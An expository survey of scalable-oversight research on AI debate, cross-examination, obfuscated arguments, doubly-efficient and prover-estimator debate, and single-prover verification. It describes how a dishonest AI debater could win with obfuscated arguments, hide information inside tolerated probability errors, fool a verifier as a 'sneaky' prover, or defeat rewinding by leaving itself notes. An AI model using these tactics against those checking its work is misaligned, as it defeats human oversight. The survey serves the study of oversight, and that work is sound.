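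In theory, the same property also expands the class of problems that a limited judge can settle with help from perfect debaters, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and would take exponentially long to check. The saved copy acts like an enormous document that its author can no longer revise, and the judge needs to see only the few entries in dispute.

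### What cross-examination requires

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team used substitutes, including backtracking. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, both returned to the original statement, the debater settled on a meaning for it, and they replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep backtracking.

The other substitute used teams of two. The teammate of the debater being questioned, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, would answer the same question. The questioner's teammate would then read both answers and guess which came from the person who had not seen the rest, and a correct guess would win the debate. The researchers had not tested this version when they published the rules, and a reader soon found a problem. A debater who expects to lose should always demand the test, because even a random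 guess wins half the time.

AI systems can be copied exactly, but the method also assumes that each debater can predict the other. The honest debater has to know which meaning its opponent will settle on so that it can attack the claim that is false under that meaning. Barnes expected this assumption to hold because both debaters would be copies of one model and share some of its internal computations. Two separately trained models would be less able to predict each other.

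More fundamentally, the game may have no equilibrium. A dishonest debater does better if its saved copies agree with one another and its opponent, another copy of the same model, cannot predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players think alike and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If a team always plays rock, the other team will predict it and play paper, but if teammates each choose at random, they match only a third of the time. They could avoid both problems by privately agreeing on a random move, but the rules give them no way to do so. Without an equilibrium, training might produce strange or unstable behaviour, and guarantees about how models behave near equilibrium would not apply.

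### Whether it reduces zero-sum pressure

Cross-examination leaves the payoffs unchanged, so one debater still gains what the other loses. Barnes and Christiano also made two changes to the scoring in *Debate update* (2020), but neither made debate much less zero-sum.

The first dealt with uncertain claims. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favoured one's probabilities over the other's. On a logarithmic scale, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, it loses a net 8.6 points and the honest debater gains the same amount. Exaggerating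 therefore lowers a debater's score overall, although one debater's gain is still the other's loss.

The second change deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which claim to pursue next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is will recover these points by exposing it, but a debater who is only stalling will not. Unless the deducted points go to the opponent, the combined score falls slightly, so the payoffs no longer sum to exactly the same total in every debate. Even so, neither debater gains from the other's success.

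Cross-examination has more effect on how a debater can win. Unsupported accusations become less useful, because a debater can quote what its opponent's copy said. The debater can't make up the exchange, since the system records both the question and the answer. A judge who accepted only recorded exchanges as evidence of what someone had said would not be misled by invented quotations like those of Kenton and colleagues' critic.

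Debaters can still gain by attacking their opponent's credibility, however. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and to rule against anyone they caught lying or misleading. Exposing a contradiction therefore wins the debate even if it reveals no important error and just makes the opponent look like a liar. Debaters can also repeat a question and show the judge only the answer that helps them most, which makes this worse. If an honest debater gives a careless answer 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one. Ten attempts almost always expose a liar who answers at random, so the rule still favours honesty, but it also rewards a dishonest questioner for repeating questions until the opponent makes a mistake. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because one slip alongside nine consistent answers looks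 different from an even split.

A debater can also use cross-examination to trap its opponent. A reader of the OpenAI rules suggested a simpler version in which a debater loses if its answer to a yes-or-no question differs from its earlier self's. The reader noted that an opponent could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest copies might well disagree. Cross-examination makes it harder to discredit an opponent with a made-up claim, but it gives debaters more reason to trick their opponents into contradicting themselves.

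### What language models have shown so far

No published experiment seems to have tested this form of cross-examination between language models, so nobody knows how much fishing and trapping it would produce. The nearest evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues' training runs, in which neither Alice, the solver, nor Bob, the critic, could question a saved copy of the other. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that Bob wrote in bold capitals and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Like many of his tactics, this did not depend on ambiguity or invented quotations, so checking Alice's earlier meaning would not have stopped it.

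A 2026 post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, proposes borrowing a different kind of cross-examination from American school and college debating. Each speaker answers questions for three minutes after an opening speech, and nobody may introduce new arguments in the final speeches. These rules could stop a critic from saving its best objection until nobody can answer it. But the person answering has heard the debate so far, and can still choose whichever meaning is convenient. The post reports no experiments. David Africa, a former champion debater who has run his own experiments with AI, replied that human debating formats teach more about how debate fails than about what it could achieve.

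Theory suggests a further limit. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical version of debate in which one player reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that seem wrong. The judge tolerates small errors because human judgement and random sampling are never exact. For a problem whose outcome is not very sensitive to such errors, the tolerance is about one sixth of a percentage point. A debater can adjust each report within that margin to convey information about an unrelated matter and still win.

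Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work. Their result shows that a debater can pass every check and reach a correct verdict while still using the debate for its own purpose, but they did not test whether trained models do this.

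### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination works when the dishonest debater is hiding something, such as which meaning it intends. Barnes and Christiano found that a debater can also win with an argument whose flaw it cannot locate. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody had managed to recover. A dishonest debater claims that this number is prime. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a prime factor. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that RSA-2048 is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. One of the two claims must therefore be false, but the honest debater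 does not know which.

The honest debater has to guess, and the dishonest one then divides the chosen range in two again. After ten rounds, the chance that the honest debater has guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024. Narrowing the range to a single number would take about a thousand rounds. In the earlier example of counting primes below 100, the honest debater always knew which half had the false count. Here, knowing which half to choose would amount to factoring the number.

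Questioning a saved copy of the dishonest debater does not help, because the debater has no hidden knowledge to reveal. The copy will consistently say that neither range contains a factor, and it will mean the same thing by this whenever the opponent asks.

The honest debater can complain that the dishonest argument must be wrong somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works, and also claim not to know where the mistake is. Any step the judge checks will be sound if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly sound if it comes from the dishonest one.

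Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool judges for long, because a judge could learn that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They used it to illustrate a more general method. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks some statement *A* that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. The second part is wrong if *A* is true, and the first is wrong if *A* is false. The debater can then split each part the same way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. A judge going through them in random order would need to check about 920 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

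Counting can go wrong in a similar way if debaters have to rely on estimates. Suppose a dishonest debater overstates the number of primes in a very large range by eight and spreads the excess evenly as the range is repeatedly halved. After ten rounds of halving, about eight of the 1,024 pieces contain an error, so an opponent who has to guess has less than a 1% chance of reaching one.

### How strong the evidence is

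The problem first appeared in the physics debates. In one, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She knew that, ignoring friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that they would differ. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge who weighed the two cases as a whole, but debate is supposed to spare the judge from doing that by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

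For the later experiments, Barnes and Christiano chose judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them careful readers who still needed the debaters' help. They also had a separate person explain what each physics question meant, so that the debaters would not spend time arguing about the wording.

They found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They also mapped out some honest arguments for comparison, and these were not much easier to judge. Each honest argument already had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any single step was between near-certainty and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which is hard for someone new to the subject.

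The honest debater could respond by arguing that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious. Barnes agreed that this was worth trying, but an expert's suspicion often rests on experience, so the honest debater can be right and still have no way to show why in the debate. A physicist, for example, may feel that a problem is simpler to solve by considering energy than by adding up forces, but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

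These findings came from a small group deliberately looking for weaknesses. Barnes told AXRP that the team had written a number of obfuscated arguments and judged by eye that they would be hard to answer. The team had not firmly shown by experiment that the strategy works, and she did not think others had to believe that it does. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) take the problem more seriously in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They point out that it arose naturally in these experiments, and they think training is likely to lead models towards it in some settings. The case of the two pipes supports the first point, since Barnes ran into the problem in an ordinary practice debate. It remains an open question whether models would learn to do this on purpose.

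If they did, cross-examination would lose much of its theoretical benefit. The result about NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors of RSA-2048. For debaters with realistic limits, Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust only the conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, roughly those for which a debater could write out a complete proof short enough to check directly. Long arguments can still be trustworthy if they are robust, meaning that they fail only when many of their steps are wrong, because a random check would then find a bad step fairly quickly.

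Obfuscation also brings back some of the pressure on debaters to discredit each other. When neither can point to a mistake, the judge has only one debater's word that the argument is sound and the other's that it is not, so each can gain by seeming more trustworthy. Later protocols try to avoid this either by making a debater write out its full argument or, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, by asking its opponent to estimate how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one.

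## Doubly-efficient debate and proofs by a single AI

Obfuscated arguments work because a debater can base its case on claims that neither side knows how to check. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by making one debater write out its whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The other debater names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the number of human judgements needed to reach the right verdict does not grow with the length of the argument. The debaters' payoffs are still opposed. More recent protocols remove the second debater, but they do not work for some tasks that debate can handle.

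### How the protocol works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind tasks such as drafting a law, where a single phrase can do great harm. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power by putting a few phrases into laws. Legislators passed the laws without realising what they were giving him. Lawyers could catch such phrases by reading every draft closely, but this would cost far too much if each reading produced only one training example.

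The protocol applies to any task that someone can describe as a list of instructions. Some steps may be ordinary calculation, and others may need human judgement. For a yes-or-no question, the debate runs as follows.

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Where the instructions call for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
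3. The judge reads that step and those entries, and checks whether the step is correct. This takes at most one human judgement.
4. If the step is correct, Alice wins and the judge accepts her answer. Otherwise Bob wins.

Suppose the procedure is to decide whether most sound studies of caffeine have found that it helps students learn. There are four studies, all of them sound. The first and third found a benefit and the other two did not, so the right answer is no. Alice wants the answer to be yes, and writes this:

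| Step | What Alice writes | Benefit | No benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study 1 is sound and found a benefit | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Study 2 is sound and found no benefit | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Study 3 is sound and found a benefit | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Study 4 has a clear flaw, so it does not count | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Most sound studies found a benefit, so the answer is yes | 2 | 1 |

Bob names step 4. The judge looks at study 4, sees no clear flaw, and rules for Bob without reading the other three studies. Alice could move the lie to another step, but she can't remove it, because a record that follows the procedure correctly at every step must end in the right answer. If she admits that study 4 is sound but leaves the count at two to one, the count is wrong. If she changes the count to two to two, step 5 is wrong. If Alice is honest, every step Bob could name will pass.

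Bob can find the bad step by carrying out the procedure himself and looking for the first place where his record differs from Alice's. This takes little more work than doing the task once. Alice may have spent much longer looking for a clever lie, but her record must still contain a wrong step. Bob can recognise it because he can evaluate each step, which he could not do in the examples of obfuscated arguments.

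The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. For a task of size *n*, the honest debater needs a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many steps, such as 2ⁿ. When *n* is 50, *n*³ is 125,000 and 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion. The 2018 analysis of debate had assumed that honest debaters could also take exponentially many steps.

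During training, the debaters use what they have learned about human judgement to predict what people would say, and a person is needed only when the judge checks a step. A procedure with a million judgement calls therefore requires at most one human judgement per debate. After training, developers can run the debate without human involvement and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### What the theorems guarantee

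The simplest theorems assume that human judgement is deterministic, meaning that the same question always gets the same answer. Another theorem allows the answers to vary. The table shows how the resource requirements grow with the number of steps *T*, the length *l* of the longest question put to a person, the memory *S* the procedure needs, and a measure of sensitivity *K*.

| Case | Honest debater's work | Judge's computing time | Human judgements | Chance of the right verdict |
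|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, judge reads only selected steps | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant | 100% |
| Fixed answers, judge reads the whole debate | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant | 100% |
| Varying answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | Grows with *K*² | At least 60% |

The first row describes the caffeine debate. In the second row's debate, Alice states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through the procedure, instead of handing over the full record. Bob then says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left, much as in the prime-counting debate. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

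The same guarantees cover problems where Alice has to find the solution herself, provided a person could check it by following a long enough argument. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice would devise a plan for answering the question, justify each part of the plan, and carry it out. Bob could challenge a step at any stage.

But people do not always agree, so in the third theorem Alice states a probability. If she thinks that three quarters of people would say a study has a clear flaw, she writes 75%. The debaters then draw the answer at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole-number part. If Alice picks 0.62 and Bob picks 0.81, the total is 1.43, which leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so they record the study as flawed. Neither debater can rig the draw, because the result is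 random as long as one of them picks at random.

Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to many people and rules for Alice if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the answer at the end of the record. The honest side wins a single debate at least 60% of the time, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

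This theorem requires that small errors in the probabilities do not add up to a large error in the answer. The number *K* measures this sensitivity. If every probability changes by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can change by at most *K* points. Suppose a plan passes only if people approve all 100 of its steps. If the chance of approval at each step falls from 99% to 98%, the plan's chance of passing falls by about 23 points, from 37% to 13%. A procedure that picks one step at random and reports the verdict on it has a *K* of 1. The protocol saves human judgement only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps.

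Even then, the constant number of judgements may be large. The published rules set the number of people to ask at 192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100, which is about 20 million when *K* is 1. The proof uses generous margins, but a leaner version would still need many judgements. The judge has to tell whether Alice's figure is within one sixth of a percentage point of the truth, and measuring a probability near 50% that precisely takes over a million answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof-checking program Lean, so the logic is sound. A developer could not use the published version as it stands, but it does show that the number of judgements need not rise with the length of the task.

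### What the challenger can gain

Alice's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her answer, and Bob's is one minus that probability, so their interests are as fully opposed as in the 2018 game. But Bob has to win differently, because his only message is the location of a step. The invented quotations that won debates for Kenton and colleagues' critic would not help him, because the judge doesn't need to trust either debater. If Bob points to step 4 and it is correct, Alice wins even if she has a reputation for lying.

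This protection holds only if the judge considers nothing but the step. Designers may want to let Bob explain his objection, since some errors are hard to see without help, but he would then have a reason to exaggerate. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, Alice already has room to persuade, because the judge asks people whether a study has the flaw she says it has, and her description could sway them.

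The debaters can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose people wrongly reject one correct step in every 200. An honest record of 2,000 steps will then contain about ten such steps, and Bob has to name only one of them to win. Alice can try to hide a false claim in a step that people tend to wrongly accept. Neither case counts as a failure under the theorems, because the right answer is defined as the result of following the procedure with people's actual judgements, mistakes included. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list judges who are wrong about some questions as an open problem.

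Bob therefore has no reason to discredit Alice, but he has a reason to look for true statements that people will not believe. This narrower form of zero-sum pressure may be easier to manage, because developers can test how often people misjudge individual steps and rewrite the instructions that lead to mistakes.

### The price of writing everything out

The largest burden falls on Alice, who must produce an argument that a person could check from beginning to end. For many questions, nobody knows of one that is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts the common view that any calculation an AI does could in principle be broken into steps that people can judge, but the result might be far too long. A model may have learned from its training data a quick way to answer a question, while the only justification a person could follow might be about as long as the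 data.

Expanding only the disputed step of an argument makes it much shorter, but brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps that make sense to an AI, and each would take another 1,000 steps to justify to a person. The full argument would have a million steps. If she first writes the short version and then expands only the step Bob challenges, she writes 2,000. But Bob may know that one of the original 1,000 steps is false without knowing which one to challenge.

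*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, Alice claims that none of her ranges contains a factor of a huge number, which she has no way of knowing. Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the result. Because he already knows the factors, he can catch her if she again says that none do.

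This works only if Bob can make test problems that look just like the real one, and the post gives examples where he can't. A reader asked why Alice wouldn't just say that she doesn't know. One reply was that this would count against her only if the debaters could show that the two problems were about equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to state this condition in a useful form. Prover-estimator debate instead requires a debater to give probabilities rather than identify a false step.

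### How a single AI can prove its answer

Every version of debate relies on one debater arguing for the truth and being able to argue as well as the other. In the ICML paper *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) asked whether a judge could manage with a single untrusted AI. Computer scientists call such an AI a prover, and they have known since the early 1990s how one prover can convince a weak judge of very complex mathematical facts.

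The older methods do not work when part of the task depends on human judgement. They turn a calculation into algebra and test it at randomly chosen numbers, which requires a formula for every step, and there is no formula for what a lawyer will think of a clause. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can efficiently check every procedure that relies on human judgement. For example, a procedure might ask a person a million yes-or-no questions and report whether the number of yeses is odd or even. One false answer would change the result, so the judge would have to check all million.

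Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by limiting the method to robust procedures. A procedure is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. They consider this a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would not mean much.

Their most economical method for robust procedures works as follows.

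1. The AI carries out the procedure and lists every question for a person, together with the answer it says the person would give.
2. It sends the judge a short code computed from the whole list. Cryptography makes it infeasible to change an entry later without changing the code.
3. It proves to the judge that it has a list matching the code, and that the procedure gives the claimed result if the answers on that list are correct. A standard cryptographic method keeps this proof short.
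4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them, and the judge puts the same questions to a person and compares the answers.

Step 3 checks the AI's reasoning but none of the human answers, and step 4 checks a random sample of these answers. If the result is false, robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list are false too, so the sample will probably include a false one.

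Suppose an AI reads 10,000 customer complaints and reports that more than half concern safety, when the true share is 44%. It must have misclassified more than 600 complaints, or 6%. If the judge has a person check 33 complaints chosen at random, the chance that the person finds no errors is at most 13%. With 100 complaints, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The same number of checks would work equally well for ten million complaints with the same percentages.

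Chen and colleagues proved that, for procedures of this kind, an honest AI can always convince the judge with a feasible amount of work. An AI with a false result convinces the judge at most half the time in one run, and repeated runs make its chance as small as the judge likes. The number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε and does not depend on the number of questions in the procedure. The proof assumes that the AI cannot break the cryptography.

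Two of their other theorems don't rely on cryptography, so even an AI with unlimited computing power could not cheat. But the judge's computing work then grows with the size of the procedure, and the number of human judgements also increases when later questions depend on earlier answers.

A final theorem drops robustness and instead assumes that the outside source of answers follows a polynomial of limited degree. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at very few points, so one false answer makes the AI's version wrong almost everywhere, and the judge can catch the error with a single question at a random point. People's judgements do not follow such polynomials, though a database can be converted into one. Answering a question at a random point then generally means combining all the database's entries, and the judge has to trust whoever does that.

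### What drops out without an opponent

With only one player, there are no opposing payoffs and no rival to discredit. The AI earns its reward by passing the judge's checks, and it would still gain from deceiving the judge into accepting a false result. Random checks, rather than a critic, protect against this.

Random checks are poor at finding a single important error. Chen and colleagues open with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, a task with almost no robustness. If one clause in 1,000 is bad, the AI needs to lie about only that clause, and the judge would have to check most of the contract to have a good chance of catching the lie.

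Chen and colleagues suggest that asking several people each question and taking the majority answer could make many tasks robust. This protects against honest mistakes scattered through the list, but not against a liar who can choose where to put the false answers. If five people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the list has 5,000 answers, and the AI has to falsify only three to make the bad clause look good. That is 0.06% of the list, so the judge would have to check more than 3,300 answers. Having one person read every clause once would take less work.

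Bob could win the same case by naming the bad clause, so an opponent is most useful when one hidden fault can ruin the whole answer. A single prover is better suited to results that rest on many small judgements, and developers don't have to train one model to attack another. Neither method covers tasks that nobody knows how to describe as a procedure, which Chen and colleagues list as an open problem.

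### Rewinding the AI and signing the answers

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the single-prover method more efficient by using saved copies of the AI, as cross-examination does. Before asking for each entry, the judge restores the AI to its state when it finished its record, so the AI can't adjust its answers to fit the judge's other questions.

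This makes the cryptographic code unnecessary. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage because AI is bringing the assumptions behind cryptography under closer scrutiny. They point to recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are. They also mention a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography, though the attack depends on those results being correct. However, rewinding's guarantee fails if the AI can leave notes for itself somewhere the judge does not restore, which may be hard to rule out for an AI with internet access.

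They tested the method on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. A classifier that saw six random pixels of an image replaced human judgement. The procedure ran the classifier on many sets of six pixels and reported whether most of its outputs were a particular digit. As the number of sets rose from 256 to 67 million, the number of checks by the judge stayed at around 76, with about a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, checking the proof took the judge about an eighth of the time needed to run the procedure directly, while the AI took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

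The experiment shows that the method works as designed, but on an easy task. Guan and colleagues selected images for which the procedure was robust. They also note that the judge could have estimated the majority with no more work by querying the classifier on a random sample, without an AI prover. A proof becomes useful when a procedure does more than count the classifier's outputs, or when later queries depend on earlier ones, and they have not yet tested such a case.

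*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) replaces both the opponent and robustness with digital signatures. Whoever answers a question, such as a doctor or a laboratory, signs the question and answer together. The AI then proves that it has a valid signature for every answer it used and that the procedure gives the claimed result. The AI cannot invent an answer without forging a signature, so the method can check even the contract with one bad clause.

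The signatures save the judge time, but the doctor still has to answer every question in the procedure, because an AI debater can predict a person's answer but not their signature. For a contract, a lawyer would have to read and sign off on every clause, which is the expense debate was meant to avoid. Signatures make more sense when the answers come from a database or an instrument.

Chiesa and colleagues mainly wanted to protect confidential data, such as the medical records used to assess whether someone is fit to work. They proved that without signatures, no method can check every procedure of this kind while keeping the data hidden, and that adding a second debater does not help.

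### Training provers and verifiers

None of this work trained an AI to write proofs. The theorems describe what an honest AI could do and which deceptions would fail, but a model still has to learn to produce the records. In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and an interactive proof that it is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach covers only calculations for which such proofs already exist, so it leaves out tasks that depend on human judgement.

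Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, also train the judge. A weaker network, the verifier, learns to choose the right answer to a question. A stronger network, the prover, is rewarded for persuading the verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is correct. The two networks have the same goal only when that answer is correct, so the verifier has to learn which arguments are reliable. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) builds on these games to create a common framework for protocols in which a limited but trusted network questions one or more powerful, untrusted networks.

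In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models to make the models' solutions to mathematics problems easier to check. They trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that a small verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that would fool it. The sneaky provers gave the verifier practice at spotting convincing errors.

A sneaky prover has no rival to accuse, so it does not learn to discredit other speakers. But it is rewarded only when the verifier makes a mistake, so the conflict is now between the AI and its judge. This may not be an improvement for developers worried about how models will treat the people they talk to, because the prover practises deceiving whoever checks its work, whereas Bob practises attacking another AI.

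## Prover-estimator debate: rules, payoffs and guarantee

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025. It lets Alice, the prover, give a short argument and expand only part of it, instead of writing it all out as in doubly-efficient debate. They aimed to allow this without letting obfuscated arguments back in. Alice still answers the question and splits her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, and does not have to identify a false one. Alice earns points by predicting whether his estimates are too high or too low.

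Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the game as zero-sum, although it can look cooperative because Bob never accuses Alice of anything. It differs from standard debate in what each player has to do to win.

### The rules

The protocol applies to yes-or-no questions. Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining smaller claims into a larger one, such as "the main claim is true if most of the subclaims are true". The debate then runs as follows.

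1. Alice answers the question.
2. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
3. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
5. The system checks Bob's new probabilities against his earlier figure and scores Alice's prediction.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 3 to 5 on it.
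7. After a fixed number of splits, the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice says whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low, and the person's verdict settles the matter.

The check in step 5 needs no human judgement. The system uses Bob's new probabilities to draw random true-or-false answers for the subclaims, then applies the agreed rule to see whether the larger claim comes out true. If Bob gave the larger claim an 80% chance, it should come out true in about 80% of draws.

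In the last round, a copy of Alice that has seen none of the debate supplies the evidence for the person to judge. This stops Alice from changing her evidence to suit the claim she has chosen, much as the saved copies in cross-examination stop a debater from changing what a word means.

### How Alice earns points

Alice's reward in each round is

*w* × *s* × (*z* − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability Bob gave the claim, and *z* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if false. Alice's prediction *s* is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight *w* sets how much the round counts. Bob's reward is the same number with the opposite sign.

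Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.8, Alice says "too high", and the round has a weight of 1. Alice earns 0.8 if the claim is false and loses 0.2 if it is true. Her average reward depends on the claim's real chance of being true:

- If the real chance is 0.8, she gains 0.8 a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 the rest of the time, so she averages zero.
- If the real chance is 0.5, she gains 0.8 half the time and loses 0.2 half the time, so she averages 0.3.

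Her average reward of 0.3 equals Bob's error. She would have lost 0.3 on average by saying "too low", so she has to know whether his figure is too high or too low. Bob can protect himself only by being accurate, because Alice can't gain on average when his figure is right.

In every round but the last, *z* comes from the random draw in step 5, so the check only tests whether Bob's estimates are consistent with each other. If he gives the main claim 0.8 but his estimates for the subclaims imply 0.5, Alice earns 0.3 times the weight on average for having said "too high". The human verdict at the end checks his estimates against something outside the debate.

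Alice can also earn a small opening reward. After step 2, the system draws yes or no at random, using Bob's probability, and gives Alice a fixed number of points if the draw matches her answer. If she says yes and Bob says 0.8, she has an 80% chance of earning the points. Her answer to the original question affects her score only through this reward.

### Why later rounds count for more

The weights grow by a constant factor each round, so the human verdict counts the most. Descriptions of the protocol seem to differ on this factor. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post that introduced the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) set a "reward ratio" *r* above 2. In the latest version of the technical paper, *r* is 1/ρ, where ρ is a measure of sensitivity that is normally above 1, so *r* is normally below 1.

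The post and the paper both give round *k* a weight of *r*ᵏ, but the post numbers the rounds upwards and the paper counts down to zero. With *r* = 3, the post's rounds 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 3, 9 and 27. With *r* = 1/3, the paper's rounds 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The paper's weights are the post's divided by 27, so each player's best move is the same under both.

The increase is meant to stop Bob from doubting answers he knows are right. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a drug works. Under the agreed rule, it works if most of nine trials are sound and found a benefit, and six of them meet both conditions. The opening reward is worth 1 point, the check on Bob's consistency has a weight of 3, and the human verdict has a weight of 9.

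If Bob is accurate throughout, Alice gets only the opening point. Bob wants to save part of that point, so he gives the drug only a 40% chance of working, and Alice says "too low". He now has to give figures for the nine trials, and he has two main options.

If he estimates the trials correctly, his new figures imply that the drug certainly works. This contradicts his 40%, and Alice earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points. He can instead stay consistent by claiming a 60% chance that two of the six good trials are unsound, without saying which two. This gives each of the six an 80% chance of being sound. Alice picks one, says "too low", and earns 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 points when a person confirms that it is sound.

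| What Bob does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Human verdict | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is accurate throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Says 40%, then estimates the trials correctly | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Says 40%, then spreads his doubt over six trials | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Either way, Bob saves 0.6 points and loses 1.8. No other set of figures would help him once he has said 40%. If all the weights were 1, Bob would lose only 0.2 points at the end by spreading his doubt. Alice would finish with 0.6 points instead of 1, and Bob would do better by doubting her.

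### Stability

Bob loses so much by doubting the drug because the result does not depend on any one trial. To cast serious doubt on it, he has to be noticeably wrong about at least one trial, and Alice can pick that trial.

Stability means that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims change the main conclusion only slightly. In the latest version of the paper, the way Alice splits a claim is ρ-stable if the combined answer has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and every pattern of errors, including errors that tend to occur together.

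In the drug example, ρ is 3. Overturning the majority takes two errors among the six good trials. Suppose exactly two of the six are wrong each time, chosen at random. Each trial is then wrong a third of the time, but the conclusion is always wrong, so its error rate is three times that of each trial.

Other arguments are much more sensitive:

- If two thirds of a large number of studies support a claim and a majority is enough, ρ is about 4.
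- If 50 of 99 studies support it, ρ is 50, because a single error among those 50 overturns the majority.
- If all 99 have to be right, ρ is 99.

Li and colleagues use the example of 50 studies out of 99 to defend a limit on sensitivity. They want the limit because people make mistakes, which is also why Chen and colleagues require robustness.

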